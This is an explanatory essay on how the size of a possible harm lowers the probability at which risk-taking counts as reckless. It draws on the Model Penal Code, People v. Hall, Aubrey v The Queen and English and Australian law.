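# How the size of a possible harm lowers the probability at which taking a risk becomes reckless

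## What makes a risk reckless

Recklessness is a form of fault, in law and in ordinary moral judgement. A reckless person knows that an act may harm somebody and does it without a good enough reason. Driving, surgery and building work all carry some chance of harm to others, so a workable standard can't condemn every known risk. A common view in both law and ethics is that the worse the possible harm, the smaller the chance of it that a person may impose on others. A rule of this kind is a sliding scale. For example, few people would object to a one in a thousand chance of scratching a stranger's car, but many would object to the same chance of killing the stranger for no better reason.

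The hard cases are those in which the possible harm is the death of everyone. If the acceptable probability keeps falling as the harm grows, it may become so low that any chance above zero counts as reckless, which would rule out a good deal of science. Physicists faced this problem before the first atomic test and again when they built large particle colliders. It has since come up with research on dangerous viruses and with advanced AI. Most of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from American criminal law.

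### Four grades of fault

In 1962 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, adopted the Model Penal Code, a model criminal statute for state legislatures to copy or adapt. Herbert Wechsler, who directed the Institute, counted thirty-four new state codes that had drawn on it by 1984, though some states took far less from it than others (foreword to *Model Penal Code*, 1985). Older law had relied on terms such as "malice aforethought" and "general intent", which Simons, in *Should the Model Penal Code's Mens Rea Provisions Be Amended?* (2003), calls confusing and easy to manipulate. The drafters replaced these terms with four states of mind: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence.

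Four drivers illustrate the difference. The first two come from Justice Elena Kagan's opinion in *Borden v. United States*, a 2021 Supreme Court sentencing case. A driver who steers at a neighbour he hates because he wants to hit him acts with purpose. A getaway driver who would prefer a clear road, but sees a pedestrian in his path and keeps going, aware that the car will run the person over, acts with knowledge. For a result such as death, knowledge means awareness that it is practically certain. Simons's example of recklessness is a speeding driver who sees a pedestrian and tells his passenger that he can probably avoid him, and that the risk is worth taking anyway. A fourth driver is negligent because he never notices the pedestrian, although any reasonable driver would have.

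Kagan ranked the four in descending order of blame. As the American Law Institute (2021) summarises her reasoning, the upper two involve a deliberate choice made with full awareness of the harm, while the lower two involve too little concern about a risk of it. The question of how small a chance can be and still count as a fault therefore arises only for the lower two. A killer who wants his victim dead has acted with purpose even if his shot was unlikely to hit.

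Negligence has a narrower meaning in the Code than in a suit for damages. In a civil suit, a person is negligent if they fail to take the care that a reasonable person would take. Under the Code, that failure must also be gross, and the person must have failed to perceive a risk that they should have perceived. A beginner who changes lanes without checking the blind spot is negligent in the civil sense but would usually not be convicted under the Code.

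The drafters of the Model Penal Code made recklessness the default among its four states of mind. If the definition of a crime doesn't specify a state of mind, the prosecution must prove at least recklessness. Many states declined to copy that rule, but recklessness is still the minimum for many crimes. Treiman points out in *Recklessness and the Model Penal Code* (1981) that the definition of recklessness therefore often determines whether a defendant is convicted.

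### The parts of the definition

The Code's definition of recklessness has four requirements, each with a different function. The person must "consciously disregard" a risk, the risk must be both "substantial" and "unjustifiable", and disregarding it must be a gross deviation from the conduct of a law-abiding person in the same situation, given the purpose of the act and the circumstances the person knew about.

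Simons finds it fairly clear from the drafters' commentary that conscious disregard requires awareness that the risk is substantial, but does not require awareness that it is unjustifiable. Otherwise, anyone who sincerely believed a project was worth the risk would have a defence, even if a jury thought the project did not warrant the danger. The criminal law scholar Joshua Dressler disagrees, and would require proof that the person was aware that the risk was very likely unjustifiable.

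A person who knows of some risk but thinks it tiny is a harder case, and courts have disagreed about it. In a 1975 New York case, the defendant killed a man with three knives and a hatchet, believing that he could stop the man's heartbeat and stab him in the chest without hurting him. The state's highest court held that the jury should have been allowed to convict him of mere negligence, since he might have failed to perceive the risk. In 1981, a Texas court upheld a conviction for reckless manslaughter after a contest to see whether one player could flip open a knife before the other drew a loaded gun. According to Simons, that court seems to have found it irrelevant whether the defendant thought the danger minimal.

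How confident a defendant was that an act was safe matters a great deal when the possible harm is large. *Beyond Belief*, an article on mistaken beliefs in criminal law, argues that courts are wrong to ask only whether a defendant's belief in safety was reasonable, because the strength of that belief determines whether the defendant was still aware of a substantial risk. Somebody who is 99 per cent sure that a gun is unloaded also thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it is loaded. Findlay Stark, a Cambridge criminal lawyer, adds that a person's belief that they are endangering others must normally be reasonable before acting despite it counts as reckless. On his view, a person who carries on despite a groundless fear of disaster is not reckless merely because they had that fear.

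Whether a risk is unjustifiable depends on what the conduct is for. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes an example from the drafters' 1955 comments, in which a surgeon performs an operation that will very likely kill the patient. The surgeon is not reckless if he or she reasonably thinks that the patient has no safer chance, so a high probability of harm is not enough for fault. The drafters said that a jury should weigh the nature and degree of the risk, the nature and purpose of the conduct, and the circumstances known to the person. They conceded that any statement of the final value judgement would beg the question, and that the jury has to decide whether to condemn the conduct.

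Robinson criticizes that concession in *Prohibited Risks and Culpable Disregard or Inattentiveness*, objecting that statutes modelled on the Code address when a violator deserves blame for disregarding a risk without first specifying which risks the criminal law prohibits. A jury can apply such a definition after the event, but it is much less useful to someone who wants to know beforehand how much risk is allowed.

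Recklessness requires a gross deviation from what law-abiding people do, because criminal punishment is for clear departures from that standard. A person can therefore take a risk slightly larger than its benefits warrant without being reckless.

The sliding scale depends on the meaning of "substantial", which Simons says can be read in two ways. On the first reading, a substantial risk is a fixed probability, say 5 per cent, whether the harm is killing someone, bruising someone or selling liquor to a buyer who turns out to be under age. On the second, the threshold varies. It might fall as the conduct becomes harder to justify, so that a man who fires a gun in the air to frighten somebody is reckless even if the chance of killing is very small. It might also fall as the harm gets worse, so that a 1 per cent risk of death could be substantial while a risk of injury would have to be at least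 10 per cent. The Colorado Supreme Court took this last view in *People v. Hall*, a case about a fatal ski collision.

The drafters did not settle the matter. In their commentary, they treat awareness of a substantial risk as a separate requirement, which favours a fixed threshold, but in a footnote they allow that a less substantial risk might be enough where there is no pretence of any justification. Larry Alexander, another criminal law scholar, would drop "substantial" and treat taking even a tiny risk as reckless if it is unjustifiable enough, and Simons regards dropping the word as one possible solution. An Australian textbook tradition goes about as far, according to the Australian Attorney-General's Department. It treats anything beyond a "bare logical possibility" of harm as a substantial risk where the conduct has no social value.

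Kagan wrote in her Supreme Court opinion in *Borden* that a reckless risk "need not come anywhere close to a likelihood", and the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, quoted the passage in a 2023 arson case. Her remark fits both a threshold that falls as the possible harm grows and a fixed threshold of 5 per cent, which is already far below a likelihood. The choice between them matters greatly when the possible harm is extreme. Under the fixed threshold, an experiment with a one in a million chance of killing everyone alive could never be reckless, however frivolous its purpose.

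### Three ways the threshold could fall

The threshold probability is the lowest probability of a given harm at which imposing the risk counts as a fault. Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, so a one in a thousand chance of killing one person has an expected harm of 0.001 deaths.

Suppose that for some activity, with its purpose and benefits held fixed, the threshold for one death is 1 in 1,000. The figure is only for illustration, and the Code contains no number at all. What should the threshold be if the same activity might kill 1,000 people at once? It could stay at 1 in 1,000, which is to have no scale. It could fall in proportion to the deaths, to 1 in a million. Or it could fall faster than in proportion, for instance with the square of the number of deaths, to 1 in a billion. All three fit one formula,

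p(N) = p(1) / Nᵃ,

where N is the number of deaths, p(N) is the threshold for that number, and the exponent a is 0, 1 or 2. The last column of the table takes the world's population as eight billion.

| Rule | Threshold for 1 death | Threshold for 1,000 deaths | Expected deaths at that threshold | Threshold for 8 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scale (a = 0) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
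| In proportion (a = 1) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 0.001 | 1 in 8 trillion |
| Faster than proportion (a = 2) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 0.000001 | about 1 in 6 × 10²² |

Under the proportional rule, conduct becomes a fault at 0.001 expected deaths, however many people are at risk. The Hand formula in the civil law of negligence, which compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent, also sets a constant threshold of expected harm when that cost is fixed. If the probability threshold instead stayed at 0.001 for disasters of every size, a person could impose just under eight million expected deaths without fault when eight billion lives were at risk. Hardly anyone would defend that as ethics, but a fixed reading of "substantial" implies it if nothing else in the law intervenes.

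A threshold that falls faster than in proportion to the harm suits people who think a thousand deaths in one disaster are worse than a thousand separate deaths, perhaps because a community can recover from scattered losses but not from its own destruction. They could reach the same threshold by keeping the proportional rule and counting the disaster as a million times as bad as one death instead of a thousand times. Supporters of the second and third rules therefore disagree partly about how to measure the harm. For extinction, this is a very large part of the disagreement, since some would count only the people now alive and others would add all the generations that could have followed.

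The threshold can also fall more slowly than the harm grows. In Simons's example, it drops from 10 per cent for an injury to 1 per cent for a death, a factor of ten, but most people would call death far more than ten times as bad as a broken arm. None of these rules gives a threshold of exactly zero for a finite harm. A zero threshold requires treating the harm as infinite or forbidding the risk by a separate rule.

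### Judgement before the outcome

By definition, whether an act is reckless depends on the circumstances the person knew about at the time. A surgeon whose patient dies was not reckless if the operation was the best chance available, and a driver who races through a crowded crossing is reckless even if he hits nobody. A good result is weak evidence about how probable the harm was, particularly when that probability was small.

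Luck does affect the charge and the sentence. A person who recklessly kills someone commits manslaughter. If nobody dies, prosecutors can rarely charge attempted reckless homicide, which American law almost universally rejects, so they charge endangerment instead. In New York, recklessly creating a substantial risk of serious physical injury is second-degree reckless endangerment, a misdemeanour. If the conduct creates a grave risk of death and shows depraved indifference to human life, it is first-degree reckless endangerment, a felony. Neither offence requires anyone to be harmed.

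Some statutes deal specifically with disasters. The Model Penal Code includes an offence of "causing or risking catastrophe", which the explanatory notes call an innovation in American law. It covers explosions, floods, releases of poison gas or radioactive material, and other means of causing potentially widespread injury or damage. Recklessly causing a catastrophe is a felony, while recklessly creating the risk of one by such means is only a misdemeanour. Pennsylvania's legislature was stricter and made the risk alone a third-degree felony, as FindLaw's *Causing or risking catastrophe* records. New Jersey sets a low threshold for "widespread". The model jury instruction in the New Jersey Courts' *Recklessly Risking Widespread Injury or Damage* (2005) puts it at serious bodily injury to five or more people, or damage to five or more homes or to a building that would normally hold at least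 25 people. The crime is complete "even if no such injury or damage occurs".

Legislators responded to the size of a harm by creating these separate offences with their own penalties, but none of them explicitly lowers the required probability as the possible harm grows. New Jersey jurors hear the usual definition of recklessness, including "substantial and unjustifiable", whether the case involves one potential victim or thousands. In New York the risk of death must be "grave", which if anything sounds like more than "substantial". Any lowering of the probability has to come from how judges and jurors read those words.

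Nobody could hold a trial after human extinction, so manslaughter and similar offences could not be applied. Endangerment offences could still apply to a risk that people took and survived, and the defendant could be a company, since "person" in the Code includes a corporation where relevant. The jury may infer from conduct and circumstances that the defendant was aware of the risk, even if no witness heard an admission. A court may also be able to stop the conduct beforehand by injunction, or a public authority may refuse a licence or attach conditions to it. They have to decide which risks to prohibit, which is Robinson's question, before anyone has done anything blameworthy.

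Outside the courts, recklessness serves as a model for moral judgement, without some of the criminal law's safeguards. To protect defendants from undeserved punishment, the criminal law requires proof beyond reasonable doubt and punishes only gross deviations from reasonable conduct. A person deciding whether to run an experiment, or a regulator deciding whether to permit it, is not punishing anyone, and so may reasonably treat a much smaller risk as reckless than a prosecutor could bring to a jury.

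## A fatal ski collision: weighing likelihood against harm in United States law

In *People v. Hall* (2000), the Colorado Supreme Court explained unusually plainly that the greater the possible harm, the less likely it needs to be for taking the risk to count as reckless. The court had to decide whether a skier who had killed a stranger should stand trial for reckless manslaughter, even though deaths from collisions between skiers are rare.

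### The collision and the 50 per cent rule

Nathan Hall, a lift operator at the Vail ski resort, had raced in high school under a coach who taught his skiers to stay in control. On 20 April 1997, the last day of the season, he finished his shift and skied down towards the base of the mountain. The slopes were not crowded. One witness, an expert skier, thought Hall was going about three times as fast as the witness was. Hall was skiing straight down the slope, leaning back with his arms out for balance, and the bumps were throwing him about. He flew off a knoll, saw people below him and could not stop. He hit Alan Cobb, who was crossing the slope, and fractured the thickest part of Cobb's skull.

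At this stage the prosecution needed only enough evidence for a reasonable person to entertain the belief that Hall was guilty. The county court found the evidence insufficient, described his conduct as skiing "too fast for the conditions", and dismissed the manslaughter charge. The district court agreed, holding that a risk of death is substantial only if death is "at least more likely than not".

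That rule is much stricter than it may sound, because the chance of killing someone on a ski run is the chance of hitting a person multiplied by the chance that the blow is fatal, and it can exceed one half only if both of those chances do. The Christian Science Monitor's *Is careening down the slope a crime?* quotes Judge David Lass, who ruled for Hall, as finding no "substantial risk of death in the event of collision". His remark concerns only the chance that a collision would be fatal, which at Hall's speed was probably higher than the chance of hitting someone. A driver who races through a red light would usually not count as reckless under the 50 per cent rule either, since most such drivers hit nobody.

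### The reversal and the verdict

The Colorado Supreme Court rejected the rule and sent Hall to trial. The district court had relied on earlier opinions that referred to the "likelihood" of death, and the justices explained that they had only meant some chance of it. They held that whether a risk is substantial depends on both the likelihood and the magnitude of the harm. A person who loads one bullet into a revolver, points it at somebody's head and pulls the trigger creates a substantial risk, even though the chance of death is no more than one in six. A high probability of some very minor harm probably isn't a substantial risk.

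The revolver example refutes the 50 per cent rule, but it is weak evidence for a sliding scale. One in six is about 17 per cent, so the gunman's risk would also exceed a fixed threshold of 5 per cent. The court's treatment of Hall is better evidence. A detective with eleven years' experience in the county knew of only two other deaths from collisions between skiers on the mountain. The justices conceded that the risk of Hall's killing anyone "was probably slight", but still thought that a reasonable person could find it substantial. The case therefore shows that a slight risk of death can be enough, but we can't tell how slight it can be because nobody put a figure on the risk.

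The justices also thought a reasonable person could find the risk unjustifiable, because Hall's skiing served only his own enjoyment. They contrasted him with the surgeon in the drafters' comments. In the justices' version, the operation has a 75 per cent chance of killing the patient, who is certain to die without it. The surgeon's risk is far larger than Hall's, but operating lowers the patient's chance of death from 100 per cent to 75.

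The jury reached its verdict in November 2000, according to The Denver Gazette. The jurors acquitted Hall of reckless manslaughter and convicted him of criminally negligent homicide. He received 90 days in jail and three years' probation, and had to pay Cobb's family $18,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Court Backs Conviction in Skier-Collision Killing*. In Colorado both offences require the same substantial and unjustifiable risk of death, but they differ in whether the defendant was aware of it. If the jurors followed the law, they found the risk substantial but doubted that Hall had been aware of it.

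Hall argued on appeal that the jury should have been able to convict him of reckless endangerment, since he might have disregarded a risk of injury but not a risk of death. In *People v. Hall*, Judge Vout (2002) rejected the argument because nobody disputed that Hall had caused a death.

### What the Utah court was doing

To support its reading, the Colorado court quoted a footnote from a Utah murder case. Fred Standiford had killed a woman, leaving 107 stab wounds. Utah law distinguished manslaughter, which required a "substantial and unjustifiable" risk of death, from a form of murder that required a "grave" one. In *State v. Standiford*, Justice Stewart (1988) saw no meaningful difference between the two phrases. He explained in the footnote that the size of a risk depends on the probability and seriousness of the harm. Because death is always serious, most people might consider "only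 some likelihood" of death a substantial risk, or even a grave one.

The Colorado opinion leaves out the words about grave risks, which were the reason for the footnote. Stewart was describing a source of confusion. Because the harm is death in both murder and manslaughter, its seriousness can't help a jury tell them apart, so he used probability instead. He directed trial judges to tell jurors that a grave risk of death means death is highly likely. A Utah appeals court applied the same distinction in *State v. Ricks* (2013). Stewart's footnote supports the idea that a modest chance of death can be enough for manslaughter, but it is a tentative remark about how people react to the prospect of death, and the rule he then made raised the probability required for murder.

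Other courts have also measured risk by probability and magnitude together. The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals did so in 2007, in the case of a mother who had left her two children with her boyfriend in a house without utilities, where he often used candles for light. Both children died in a fire. The court overturned her conviction for recklessly injuring a child, so a risk is not always substantial even when the possible harm is death.

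### Whether the harm counts twice

On the Colorado court's reading, jurors consider the size of the harm when they decide whether a risk is substantial. They then decide whether the risk is unjustifiable by weighing the purpose of the conduct "relative to how substantial the risk is". The size of the harm therefore seems to count against the defendant twice, because it has already helped make the risk substantial.

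Some notation helps to test this. Let p be the probability of the harm, H its size, and B the value of the conduct, measured in the same units as H. Suppose that jurors combine probability and magnitude by multiplying them, which the court did not require. A risk is then substantial if the expected harm pH exceeds some minimum s, and unjustifiable if pH exceeds B. A reckless risk must meet both conditions, so

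p > max(s, B) / H.

The threshold probability falls only in proportion to the harm, so it halves if the harm doubles. The harm appears in both conditions, but each compares the same expected harm with a different limit, so this reading does not in itself count the harm twice.

Jurors could still count the harm twice. They might first accept a slight risk as substantial because death is so serious, and then ask whether an afternoon's fun could justify "a substantial risk of death". By then they may have forgotten that the risk was slight. In effect they would be comparing B with pH², and the threshold would fall with the square of the harm, as in the fastest of the three rules in the previous section. The court did not warn against this. Some critics think the Code's definition is too complex for juries, but Treiman, in *Recklessness and the Model Penal Code*, suggests that it is no more complex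 than negligence in a civil suit. That may be true of the Code's wording, but the Colorado reading makes one part of the definition depend on another.

Some states define recklessness more clearly, as the conscious and unjustifiable disregard of a substantial risk. Simons credits Treiman with pointing this out. In this wording, "unjustifiable" describes the person's choice, and jurors can decide how large the risk is before they consider the reasons for taking it.

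If the harm already counts under "unjustifiable", "substantial" seems less necessary. Larry Alexander would drop the word, and some legal systems outside the United States do without it. "Substantial" adds the minimum s. Without s, when conduct has no value and B is therefore zero, taking a risk of any probability above zero would be reckless. Simons, in *Retributivism Refined*, imagines an unfriendly critic who finds that absurd. The Colorado reading avoids this result and still lets the probability threshold fall as the possible harm grows, because its minimum is an amount of expected harm and not a fixed probability.

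### Skiing, or skiing out of control

The probability of a death also depends on how one describes the conduct. The county court had asked about skiing too fast for the conditions, which seldom kills anyone. The Colorado Supreme Court said that a court may not describe conduct so generally that the description leaves out what made it dangerous. For example, driving a truck is fairly safe unless it is on a highway and its brakes are failing. Installing a heater usually carries little risk, but a defendant in Connecticut had made it dangerous by wiring a 120-volt heater to a 240-volt circuit.

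The probability of killing someone can change greatly depending on how the skier's conduct is described. Suppose, with invented figures, that one ski run in five million ends with the skier killing somebody else, and that one run in 10,000 is as wild as Hall's. If these wild runs account for all the deaths, the chance of killing someone is 1 in 5 million for skiing and 1 in 500 for skiing out of control. Hall's conduct would then meet a threshold of 1 in 1,000 under the second description but not the first.

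The court did not say how much detail is too much. A complete description would include Hall's exact speed and line and Cobb's path, and on those facts the collision was bound to happen.

### Johnson's defence of objective probability

Courts often say that the risk in a criminal case is objective, meaning it does not depend on what the defendant thought the odds were. Many theorists doubt that objective probabilities exist. Eric Johnson, a law professor at the University of Illinois, sets out two of their objections and tries to answer them.

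One objection is that, given all the facts, every harm has a probability of zero or one. Johnson (2011), in *Knowledge, Risk, and Wrongdoing*, illustrates this with *Commonwealth v. Malone*, a Pennsylvania case from 1946. Malone put one bullet into a five-chamber revolver, aimed it at a friend and pulled the trigger three times. The third pull killed the friend. The court put the chance of death at 60 per cent or more. Johnson thinks this is misleading because, unless Malone had committed beforehand to three pulls, each was a separate act, with a risk of 20 per cent, then 25, then about 33. But someone who knew that the bullet was in the third chamber would have put the risk at zero for the first two pulls and 100 per cent for the third.

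The usual solution is to ask what probability a reasonable person would have estimated. The other objection is that any choice of which facts a reasonable person knows is arbitrary. Johnson's example is a Californian whose two Presa Canario dogs mauled a neighbour to death, where it is unclear how much a reasonable person would know about the breed. Alexander, Kimberly Ferzan and Stephen Morse conclude that only the defendant's own estimate of the probability should matter.

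Johnson's solution is to calculate the probability from what the defendant knew. Under the Model Penal Code, jurors must judge the nature and degree of the risk in light of "the circumstances known to him". A belief must at least be true and justified to count as knowledge, so the calculation excludes the defendant's mistaken beliefs, as well as facts he was unaware of. Malone knew that the gun had five chambers and one bullet, so the probability that it would fire on the first pull was one in five, whatever he believed about his luck.

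The wording comes from the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who used it in *The Common Law* (1881). In 1884 he relied on the idea when he upheld the manslaughter conviction of a doctor who had kept a patient in kerosene-soaked flannels for three days. Wechsler traced the phrase to Holmes in a 1937 article, long before he directed work on the Code. Johnson also notes that the drafters wrote "as he believes them to be" in other sections, so they evidently saw the difference between knowledge and belief. Their later commentary muddled the point, and scholars overlooked it.

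Johnson uses police searches to show that such a probability can be objective. When a search requires probable cause, judges decide whether it existed from the facts the officer knew. The officer's own estimate of the odds can be wrong and does not decide the question. A defendant's estimate can also be wrong, though it still matters to the separate question of how blameworthy the defendant was.

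This helps a good deal with the problem of description. Hall knew that he was going very fast and had lost control, and he could be expected to know that other people might be on the slope. He did not know where Cobb was until he was in the air. These facts support roughly the description "skiing fast and out of control above other skiers", which is close to the one the Colorado court used.

On this measure, a person who has not found out about a danger creates less risk than someone who has. Holmes seems to have seen this problem, since he wrote in *The Common Law* that an act can be wrong if the dangerous circumstances "are or ought to be known", but that brings back the question of what a reasonable person knows. The formula also identifies the relevant facts without showing how to derive a probability from them. Johnson admits that probability theorists disagree about whether a body of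 evidence fixes a single probability. Holmes relied on common experience to get from the facts to a probability. Common experience is a good guide to the danger of revolvers and a tolerable guide to the danger of skiing, but there is none for an experiment that nobody has run before.

### One death or billions

Any probability the jurors agree on must be the probability of a particular harm. Johnson (2013) explains that, since the Model Penal Code, lawyers have considered the required state of mind separately for each element of a crime. In manslaughter the harm is "the death of another person". The victim need not be anyone in particular, so Hall could be reckless towards whoever happened to be below him. But the offence has the same definition whether the conduct might kill one skier or everyone alive.

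A juror who considers only the probability of "the death of another person" ignores how many people could die. For example, a factory's emissions might expose each of eight billion people to an independent one in a million chance of death, while an experiment might have a one in a million chance of killing all eight billion together. Each has an expected harm of 8,000 deaths. The juror will find the factory's risk enormous, because it is almost certain to kill somebody, and the experiment's risk tiny, because it will almost certainly kill nobody.

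A court could extend the Colorado reading to cover the number of deaths. The justices referred to the potential magnitude of the harm without limiting it to a single victim, and jurors could also consider the number when they decide whether a risk is unjustifiable. This would still be an extension, because Hall killed one man and endangered a handful of others, and the justices compared death with very minor harm but did not compare one death with many.

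For murder by depraved indifference, by contrast, Utah does not lower the required probability of death when more people could die. The Utah Code (2025) still requires "a grave risk of death to another individual", and on Stewart's definition that means death must be highly likely. Someone who knowingly took a one in a thousand chance of destroying a city, and did destroy it, would not be guilty of that form of murder, however many people died.

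## An HIV transmission case: when a bare possibility is enough

In *Aubrey v The Queen* (2017), Australia's highest court, the High Court, made the threshold for recklessness depend on the value of the conduct as well as on the harm. The court reasoned that a person who does something of no value can be reckless for ignoring a "bare possibility" of harm. The risk in the case itself was much greater.

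### Possibility or probability

Michael Aubrey tested positive for HIV in April 2002, and doctors warned him to use condoms to avoid infecting others. In January 2004 he began a sexual relationship with a man the court called GB, and told GB he did not have the virus. The court's summary of the facts, *Aubrey (MA) v The Queen*, records that they had anal sex without a condom many times over the following months. GB, who had regularly tested negative until then, tested positive that year.

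Prosecutors in New South Wales brought two alternative charges. The jury acquitted Aubrey of infecting GB on purpose but convicted him of "maliciously inflicting grievous bodily harm", and he received five years in prison, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's case note. The statute at the time defined "maliciously" to include "recklessly". On appeal, Aubrey argued that he was reckless only if he had foreseen that GB would probably catch the virus. All five judges held that foreseeing the possibility was enough.

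His argument relied on a 1985 murder case, in which the same court had required foresight that death or grievous bodily harm was probable. Three of its judges later explained this requirement in *Director of Public Prosecutions Reference No 1 of 2019* (2021). A person who goes ahead knowing death is probable is almost as much to blame as one who intends to kill, so the law can call both murderers. Reckless injury does not require such a comparison.

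In New South Wales, a possible injury can be enough for an injury offence, but reckless murder requires a probable death. The required probability is higher for death than for injury because murder is such a serious charge. Greater possible harm can still lower the required probability within one offence, but this pattern may be reversed between offences.

### The value of the act

The judges in *Aubrey* held that how much harm a person must foresee to be reckless is "logically connected" to how reasonable the act is. This avoids treating everyone who drives a car or plays a contact sport as reckless just because they foresee a possible injury. The judges thought jurors would usually make the connection by common sense, without special instructions.

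The Victorian Law Reform Commission, which advises the state of Victoria on its laws, explains in its report *Recklessness* that the test is supposed to depend on the act's social utility. If the act has none, a person who ignores a "mere possibility" of harm is reckless. If it has even slight utility, the person must foresee "a real possibility" of harm. The High Court's examples of acts with no social utility were a man stabbing a horse with a hay fork and a thief ripping a gas meter from the mains to steal the money inside, which caused a leak that injured somebody asleep in the house.

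Aubrey had conceded at his trial that he knew there was a real possibility of infecting GB. The judges therefore did not need to decide whether foresight of a bare possibility would have been enough to convict him, and they said that the jury could not have convicted him on that basis. The legal magazine *LSJ* overstates the ruling when it reports that such foresight was sufficient in his case. The High Court's remark about worthless acts was considered, but the verdict did not depend on it.

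It isn't clear how much social utility Aubrey's conduct had. Most people value sex, but he could have used a condom, or told GB the truth and let him decide. His conduct should be compared with these safer alternatives. In the notation used for the Colorado case, where a risk is unjustifiable if the expected harm pH exceeds the value B, B should be the extra value of acting dangerously rather than safely. For Aubrey that was small, however much he valued the relationship.

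Justice James Edelman, one of the judges in *Aubrey*, later preferred to ask whether the risk was unreasonable, because the term "social utility" suggests adding up everyone's welfare. He would weigh, among other things, the probability and magnitude of the harm, the expense and inconvenience of reducing it, and any conflicting responsibilities. A field surgeon may reasonably use an unsterilised scalpel if the operation is urgent. Edelman also quoted the criminal lawyer Fisse, who thought a foreseen possibility should be enough where "the nature of the risk does not warrant the taking of even slight chances". On this approach, the probability required for recklessness can be lower because the act has little value or because the harm is very serious.

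### Victoria's higher threshold

Victoria's courts had required more foresight than this since 1989. In *R v Campbell* (1995), a man's gun went off during an argument and seriously injured a bystander. The trial judge told jurors the man was reckless if he knew serious injury might occur. Victoria's Court of Appeal held that he had to foresee that serious injury would probably occur.

After *Aubrey*, the state's chief prosecutor asked the courts to abandon this rule. A jury instructed to apply the probability test had just acquitted a man accused of kicking somebody in the head. In 2021 the High Court of Australia kept the test by four votes to three, though hardly any of the judges defended it as the best definition of recklessness. The three dissenters had no doubt that *Campbell* was wrong. Edelman also thought it wrong in principle, but he voted to keep it because Victorian courts had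 applied it for 26 years and a change would make some past conduct criminal. The other three judges in the majority relied on what Victoria's parliament had done since *Campbell*. In 1997, for example, it raised the maximum sentence for recklessly causing serious injury from 10 years to 15, apparently assuming that offenders had foreseen a probable injury. The equivalent offence in New South Wales carried a maximum of 10 years.

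Edelman gave an example in which the choice of test would matter. A motorist speeds along a quiet country road at midnight without headlights and seriously injures a pedestrian. He knew that somebody might be on the road but had no reason to think it likely. He might be acquitted under Victoria's test, but a jury that only had to find that he foresaw a possible injury would be much more likely to convict him, because his driving was clearly unreasonable.

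The two tests are closer than their names suggest. In Victoria a risk can be "probable" without being more likely than not. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *5.4 Recklessness*, a guide to Australia's federal criminal code, Victorian courts used to require a risk above 50 per cent but dropped that requirement when they had to deal with Russian roulette. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Definitions of recklessness* cites a High Court decision that equates "likely" with "real and not remote". That seems very close to the "real possibility" that *Aubrey* requires for acts of slight value, so the tests differ most when an act has no value.

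A Victorian jury might well have convicted Aubrey too. Suppose, with invented figures, that each act of unprotected sex had a 1 per cent chance of infecting GB. The chance of infecting him over fifty acts would then be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent. Infection would be unlikely on any one night but a likely enough result of the relationship, so the verdict could depend on whether the jury considered a single act or the whole relationship.

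After the 2021 decision, the Victorian Law Reform Commission compared the state's law with the law in several other places. It advised against copying New South Wales, whose courts it accused of "rather tortured attempts" to distinguish degrees of possibility. It also rejected English law as a model and found no definition elsewhere that was clearly preferable to Victoria's. It objected that jurors have to apply the definition, and that asking them to judge whether a risk was reasonable makes their task harder. That is a good reason for caution in a criminal court, but it doesn't establish which risks a laboratory or a regulator should accept.

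### Known risks in England and in Australia's federal code

English law does not require a risk to be probable or substantial. In *R v G* (2003), the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that people are reckless if they are aware of a risk and it is unreasonable to take it in the circumstances known to them. The decision overturned a 1982 rule under which people could be reckless about an obvious risk they had never considered. Lord Bingham thought it "neither moral nor just" to convict somebody because of what another person would have noticed.

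The English definition deliberately sets no minimum probability. In 1978 the Law Commission, which advises on reform of English law, had explained that the definition need not specify a degree of risk. It gave the example of a juggler who performs with a dozen Indian clubs after many years without an accident. He knows there is a very remote chance that he will misjudge a throw and hurt a spectator, and one night he does. He isn't reckless, because the risk was reasonable to take. If he had thrown the clubs for no reason, taking the same remote chance could have been reckless, because the definition doesn't exclude a risk merely for being small.

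According to Stark's *The Reasonableness in Recklessness* (2019), if recklessness required a substantial risk, some risks would be so small that nobody would have to justify taking them. Stark calls the requirement plausible but controversial.

Australia's federal code does require a "substantial" risk. Its drafters took the definition from the Model Penal Code but left out the requirement that disregarding the risk be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would act. The Attorney-General's Department suspects that they chose "substantial" because it is vague, since the same word has to apply to both murder and the most trivial federal offences.

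According to the textbook *Howard's Criminal Law*, any risk above a "bare logical possibility" is substantial when the conduct is worthless, and the more society accepts the conduct, the greater the risk must be to count as substantial. The guide reports this view without endorsing it, and most of the other textbooks it mentions are more cautious.

Anything that doesn't contradict itself is a bare logical possibility. It is logically possible that whistling in the street will start an earthquake, but there is no evidence that it might. Howard's phrase is best understood as requiring some reason to think the harm could happen. This excludes fantasies but sets no minimum probability for a danger supported by evidence.

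Courts have hardly ever had to test these limits. The guide found no reported case in which a defendant escaped a charge of recklessness by showing that the risk was justified. It suggests that prosecutors rarely bring cases where this defence could succeed, and that defences such as duress and emergency cover most of the others. There is therefore little legal authority for punishing people who take tiny risks, and the fullest argument for doing so comes from theorists.

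### Condemning every unjustified risk

Alexander, Ferzan and Morse (2009), in *The Essence of Culpability*, argue that whether a risk is substantial can't be separated from whether it is justified. The chapter is from their book *Crime and Culpability*, where they propose replacing the whole list of crimes with a single rule against taking unjustified risks with other people's interests. Under this rule, purpose and knowledge are extreme forms of recklessness. A person who knows that an act will kill believes the probability is close to 100 per cent, and a person who wants to kill usually has one of the worst possible reasons for acting.

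To apply the rule, one adds up all the harms the person thinks the act might cause, each multiplied by the probability he or she gives it. One then does the same for the benefits. Roughly, the act is culpable if

Σ pᵢHᵢ > Σ qⱼBⱼ,

where pᵢ is the believed probability of harm Hᵢ and qⱼ is the believed probability of benefit Bⱼ. There is no minimum on the left-hand side, so a pointless act is culpable at any believed probability above zero, whether or not the harm occurs.

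In a 2010 review of the book, Simons illustrates the theory's consequences with a man called Franklin, who strolls through a crowd instead of staying at home solely because he hopes somebody will bump into him and get hurt. The chance of injury is minuscule and nobody is hurt, but under the theory Franklin has committed a crime.

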